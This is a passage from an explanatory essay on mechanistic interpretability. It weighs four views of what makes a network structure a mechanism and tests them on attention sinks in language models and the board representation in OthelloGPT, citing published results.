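Bali and colleagues warn that, without checks across models, reported circuits "risk being stochastic artifacts". The warning applies to claims about transformers in general, and an unusual circuit can still be real in the network that has it. Their own results lend some support to this, because in deeper layers the heads that recurred least tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy. An analyst who finds a circuit in only one of ten seeds still has reason to check it again, because errors and lucky choices of examples also tend not to recur. The appropriate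 check is an intervention on that network.

A structure can also recur everywhere without being an emergent mechanism. At the first token, every attention head in a GPT-style transformer gives all its attention to that token, because the architecture allows nothing else. This holds for every seed, size and dataset, and for random weights too, so training did not produce it. Comparing trained networks with random ones reveals cases like this, which comparisons among trained networks alone would miss.

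Structures that recur because of the data can still count as emergent mechanisms, because training produces them. Edge detectors probably appear in so many vision networks because edges are common in photographs and useful for nearly every visual task. Similarly, unrelated animals have evolved eyes under similar pressures, and their eyes are still mechanisms for seeing.

A structure does not have to recur to be a mechanism, and how much recurrence counts as evidence depends on the claim. Showing that transformers generally learn to copy with induction heads requires studying many models, preferably with different data and objectives. To show that one particular transformer copies this way, researchers need to intervene on that transformer. Finding the same heads in other seeds only gives them a reason to expect the intervention to succeed.

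## How the criteria combine, tested on two disputed structures

A researcher who has tested a structure's causal role, separability, timing and recurrence still has to decide what the results add up to. There are at least four ways to combine them:

- The strict view: a mechanism must meet all four criteria.
- The causal view: a mechanism must have an organised causal role, and the other three criteria are only evidence for one.
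- The cluster view: a mechanism must meet enough of the criteria, but no particular one.
- The practical view: a structure is a mechanism if treating it as one helps people predict and control the network.

We can test these views on two structures that researchers still dispute. One is the heavy attention that many heads in language models give to the first token of any text. The other is a representation of the board in a transformer trained on the game Othello.

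### All four criteria, or only one

The best argument for the strict view is that each criterion rules out errors that the others don't, so a structure that meets all four is unlikely to be a fluke. The rotation circuit for modular addition is a counterexample to the strict view, which would exclude the circuit in networks that learned it without a sudden improvement.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, are similarly strict about causal role alone. They propose three tests of a circuit:

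- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the score of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path that researchers add to it.

They tried these on two circuits compiled from programs and four learned ones, including one that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

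| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits closest to the ideal are therefore ones that training did not produce. The learned circuits were still far from random. For example, the indirect-object circuit was more faithful than most random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, although researchers could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect. Passing the first two tests means only that they detected no difference or dependence in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one that exists.

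The causal view is simpler to justify because the minimal definition of a mechanism requires a causal role but none of the other three criteria. Two published proposals come close to this view. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that many studies stop after finding a component that affects behaviour. They want explanations to cover four levels, which they illustrate with the recall of facts.

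| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem the network solves | Given "France" and "capital", return "Paris" |
| The algorithm | Raise the scores of words associated with each input, combine the scores and choose the highest |
| The basic operations | A memory that returns stored information when its input matches a pattern |
| The parts that carry them out | MLP layers or attention heads |

They also ask how likely a method is to show that a proposed mechanism is absent, and recommend that its predictions at least differ from those for an untrained model. They look for mechanisms that recur across starting points, mainly because researchers want to make claims about whole classes of models.

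Hu and colleagues use an example from mice to separate the role of each part from the organisation of the whole. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

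Hu and colleagues treat recurrence as a way to help researchers choose what to explain. If an algorithm stays the same across networks while the heads that carry it out change, the algorithm may be better to study than the heads. They describe their principles as a procedure to repeat and revise, not a checklist, so they would reject the strict view.

### Choosing between explanations

The causal view has trouble when two incompatible explanations both seem to describe an organised causal role. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports such a case, in which two studies of the same algorithmic task proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. A suitable intervention could rule one out, but researchers still need a way to choose between them before anyone runs it.

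Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose comparing explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must first meet the four conditions in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, one of which is that it traces a causal chain. The virtues then rank the explanations that qualify. They give most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

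log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complex E is. Suppose an account of how GPT-2 small picks names predicts one sentence badly, and someone adds an exception for it. If the exception improves the first term by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to state, the total falls by 7, so the account was better without it.

This proposal adds a cluster of virtues, including simplicity, to a causal requirement. Because these virtues belong to explanations rather than to the network itself, they can help researchers judge which mechanism a network has, but they don't make a structure a mechanism.

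The cluster view applies similar reasoning to the structures themselves. Its best argument is that scientists rarely apply terms by strict conditions, and the new mechanists have mostly declined to give any. It also lets researchers reach a verdict when they lack evidence on one criterion. But suppose a scheduled change in training makes one direction in the residual stream grow suddenly in every run, and no later layer uses it. This structure appears abruptly, recurs and is separate from everything else, which meets three of the four criteria, but it isn't a mechanism because it produces nothing.

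The practical view suits people who mainly want to change a model's behaviour or anticipate its errors, and who may accept an explanation that is only a useful surrogate for the network. The dormant direction in GPT-2 small is a counterexample, because patching it changed the model's answers as predicted even though the model did not normally use it. Researchers can also locate something relevant and still be unable to control it. Vilas and colleagues cite a study in which researchers found the layers of a GPT model that carried a fact but did not learn from this how to edit the fact effectively.

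### Why language models attend to the first token

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, which often just marks the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. About 46% of heads did so in the 8-billion-parameter model, and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

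The network computes this attention, so it is not an artifact in the sense used here. An analyst would create an artifact by inferring from it that the first token is important to the text's meaning. The dispute is about whether the sink does anything or is only a by-product of softmax, the function that turns a head's match scores into proportions that sum to one.

One answer is that the sink lets a head contribute almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker's value vector, which the head would copy, is the smallest in the text they examined, so attending to it barely changes the residual stream at the current position.

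Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax makes a sink unavoidable on one task of this kind. At a trigger token, the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens, leaving out the start marker. At every other token, it has to output zero. For a model with one attention layer, the argument is roughly this:

1. The output is the sum of αⱼvⱼ over the tokens so far, where vⱼ is the value of token j and the proportions αⱼ sum to 1.
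2. At an ordinary token the output must be close to zero, whatever the content of the text, so attention has to go to tokens with values close to zero.
3. The ordinary tokens cannot all have values close to zero, because the model needs their content to compute the average at the trigger.
4. The start marker has no content that the model needs, so its value can be zero, and nearly all the attention must go there.

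With ReLU in place of softmax, the token weights no longer have to sum to one, so they can all be zero. Ran-Milo proves that such a model can solve the task without a sink, and the trained models behaved as the proofs predict. The result for multi-layer softmax networks is weaker, since it guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. Real heads may also tolerate outputs that are small but not extremely close to zero.

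### How a sink forms

In most current language models, the first token also acquires a few enormous activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these "spikes" lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text.
2. This moves its vector towards a direction that one or two early MLP blocks amplify strongly. They write values, often in the thousands, into a few coordinates of the residual stream.
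3. Before each later layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales every vector to a standard length. The spikes dominate the result, so the vector is almost the same whatever the first token is.
4. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant, and in some heads the queries match it better than they match other keys.

Vectors with three coordinates illustrate the third step. If two tokens have the vectors (3000, 2, −1) and (3000, −4, 5), rescaling each to a length of √3 gives about (1.73, 0.001, −0.001) and (1.73, −0.002, 0.003). In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced spikes in the first position.

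Spikes are only one way to produce a sink. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and changed one part of the design at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
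| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |

The second and third designs greatly reduce the spikes but keep the sinks, without predicting any worse. A standard model therefore makes sinks partly through spikes, but it does so because of the normalisation its designers chose. The last row is harder to interpret because smaller heads also limit the model in other ways.

### What happens without a sink

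Removing a sink from a trained model can greatly increase its loss. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start marker always in the first position. When they left out the marker at test time, the sink rate fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of that increase may come from the unfamiliar input, since the model had never processed a text without the marker. A similar model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was 2.70.

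Models can do without sinks if they have another way to turn heads off. Sun and colleagues added gates, which multiply a head's output by a learned amount. When each head had its own gate and the gate depended on the current activations, sinks disappeared and perplexity barely changed. Strong sinks remained when the gate depended only on a token's position or identity, and sinks were more common when all heads shared one gate per token than when each head had its own. These results are the best evidence that sinks turn individual heads off depending on the input.

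Barbero and colleagues suggest a broader function, which is to limit how much information attention layers mix between tokens. Too much mixing could make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. When they changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through the network if they had removed the start marker. Their account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both. The finding about longer texts is only weak support, since a head would also need to ignore more tokens in a longer text. The two accounts are compatible, because a head that contributes nothing doesn't mix information between tokens.

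Sinks seem to appear gradually. Barbero and colleagues' small models had none at first and accumulated them during training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, increasing the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio from 46% to 63%. Sinks do recur across many kinds of model, including BERT, multimodal models and vision transformers, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). But Ran-Milo notes that they don't appear in models with gated attention or in Mamba models, which use a different architecture. Softmax transformers all share the constraint that makes sinks useful, so finding sinks in many of them is weak evidence that sinks are useful in general.

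A sink can be both a consequence of softmax and a mechanism. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when there is nothing relevant to attend to, and the sink is how trained heads handle this. The sink is also emergent in the sense used here, because the designers chose softmax but did not design the arrangement of keys and values, and because a short description, "attend to the first token unless the pattern is present", predicts much of what a head like the apostrophe head does.

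### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. In 2024, Timothée Darcet and colleagues reported that some patches, often in plain background, acquire much longer vectors than the rest and attract a large share of attention. These patches appeared only in the larger models of the family they studied, and only after about a third of training in the model they followed. When they trained models with extra blank tokens, called registers, the registers took over this role and left the image patches unaffected.

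*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a sparse set of "register neurons". When the experimenters activated these neurons at another location, the long vector moved there, even to an extra token outside the image. The attention maps became easier to read, and the model performed about as well as one retrained with registers. These results show that the neurons produce the long vectors and that the model doesn't depend on which patch has one, but not that the model could work without any.

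These tokens may do a different job from sinks in language models. According to *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026), a probe can classify images from the added registers about as well as from the token that normally summarises the image. The registers therefore contain information about the whole image, whether or not later layers use it. In a language model, by contrast, normalisation erases most of the differences between spike tokens.

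The two kinds of spike can also be causally linked. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studies models that process images and text together. Preventing the image's spike token from attending to the text's spike token suppressed the image spike on 75–100% of images.

How researchers define these tokens can create an artifact. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. Every model has a longest 2%, so finding these outliers does not show that a model has a distinct group of such tokens. Showing this requires another test, such as the paper's comparison of how similar the outliers and the other tokens are.

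### The board inside OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then change colour.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT on lists of moves without giving it the rules, then used non-linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on a random network and 1.7% on the trained one. Training evidently made a large difference. But linear probes did poorly, so the non-linear probes might have worked out some of the board themselves rather than reading it from the network.

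Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Let c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Then

m = cp

is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the network stores m, a probe for colour has to compute c = mp. A linear probe can add m and p but cannot multiply them, so it may fail even though the network represents the board.

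*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a floor, the accuracy a simpler strategy could reach from where players placed pieces, without working out which pieces later changed colour. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.745, below the floor, but the one for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.986 and closed 92% of the gap above the floor. The activations therefore contain the results of the colour changes as well as a record of the moves.

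To test whether the network uses this information, researchers edit it. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives the usual method, which adds a multiple of a probe's direction w to the activations h in each layer:

h → h + γw

Suppose a row in Othello contains one of my pieces, then one of yours, then an empty square. I can play in the empty square because that traps your piece. If a researcher changes the middle piece to mine, that row no longer makes the move legal. Editing OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board changed its predictions to moves that were legal on the edited board. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the right moves for a position the game had not reached.

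Editing every layer may push the activations outside their normal range, and *MetaOthello* warns that it can change the network more than necessary. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing one layer of the original model also worked, though less well than editing several. It suggests that the layers build the board gradually while using it, as people use scratch paper. If so, it would be a mistake to look for the board in only one layer.

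The directions may not be unique either. *MetaOthello* trained transformers on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of the game. A probe trained on one version could edit boards in another nearly as well as that version's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The games may share one internal board, or several nearby directions may have much the same effect.

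### Many local rules

A network could track the board using many separate rules, each for a few squares, instead of learning the general rule for changing colours. One such rule might be "if a piece has just landed here and these two neighbours are yours, mark them as mine". A study cited by *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) and by Krakauer and colleagues similarly described the network as a "bag of heuristics".

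Local rules and an internal board are compatible. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the usual account as two steps: the network updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves. Local rules could carry out the first step. If they instead produced predictions from past moves without using the board, editing the board should not change the predictions in the way the rules of the game require. If the first step consists of many special cases, the simple description "apply the rules of Othello" may fail in positions they don't cover, though the second step could still have a simple description in terms of the board.

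The board state is also only part of a mechanism, which has to include how the network writes and reads that state. The paper on rule-based neurons cites earlier work that found the board even in a one-layer, one-head transformer, though less clearly than in deeper ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* describes retraining seven kinds of language model on the game and presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

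In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a broader claim, that predicting sequences gives a model an understanding of what produced them. They trained sequence models further on small sets of examples from new tasks and checked whether the models extended the examples as the true state of the game would suggest. The Othello models did poorly. One model trained to reconstruct boards often got squares wrong, but its boards still allowed the right next moves. The models seem to retain enough of the board for their original task but don't readily apply the rest to new tasks. This is consistent with a probe accuracy of 0.986, because a probe tests what someone can recover from the activations, while Vafa's test measures what a model learns easily from new examples.

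Image generators offer a similar case. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes on a diffusion model and recovered the depth of the scene, meaning how far away each part is. The probes worked early in the process, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. Editing the internal representation changed the layout of the finished picture, so the evidence again includes an intervention as well as a probe. Such an edit is harder to judge than one in Othello, because the rules of the game give an exact list of legal moves, while many different pictures fit the same depths. The floor for a depth probe should include how well position alone predicts depth, since things at the bottom of a photograph are usually closer.

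### What each view concludes

The causal view is the most useful for judging both structures because it requires a named phenomenon. Under this view, the sink is a mechanism for keeping heads inactive, but not for understanding the first word. The board is part of the mechanism for predicting legal moves, but whether the model can use it for anything else remains open.

| | Attention sink in a language model | Board state in OthelloGPT |
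|---|---|---|
| Organised causal role | Yes: it lets a head contribute almost nothing | Yes: edits change the predicted moves as the rules require |
| Separable parts | Partly: designers can remove spikes and keep sinks, but many heads share one sink | Partly: researchers can edit single squares, but several layers build and use the board |
| Abrupt appearance | No: sinks accumulate during training | Not established |
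| Recurrence | Wide among softmax transformers, but absent with suitable gates | Found in several kinds of model trained on Othello |
| Strict view | Not a mechanism | Not shown to be part of one |
| Causal view | A mechanism for keeping heads inactive | Part of the mechanism for predicting legal moves |
| Cluster view | A mechanism, if partial separation counts and three criteria are enough | Part of a mechanism, on the same conditions |
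| Practical view | A mechanism, since it helps predict what removing the first token will do | Part of a mechanism for steering moves, but a poor guide to how the model adapts to new tasks |
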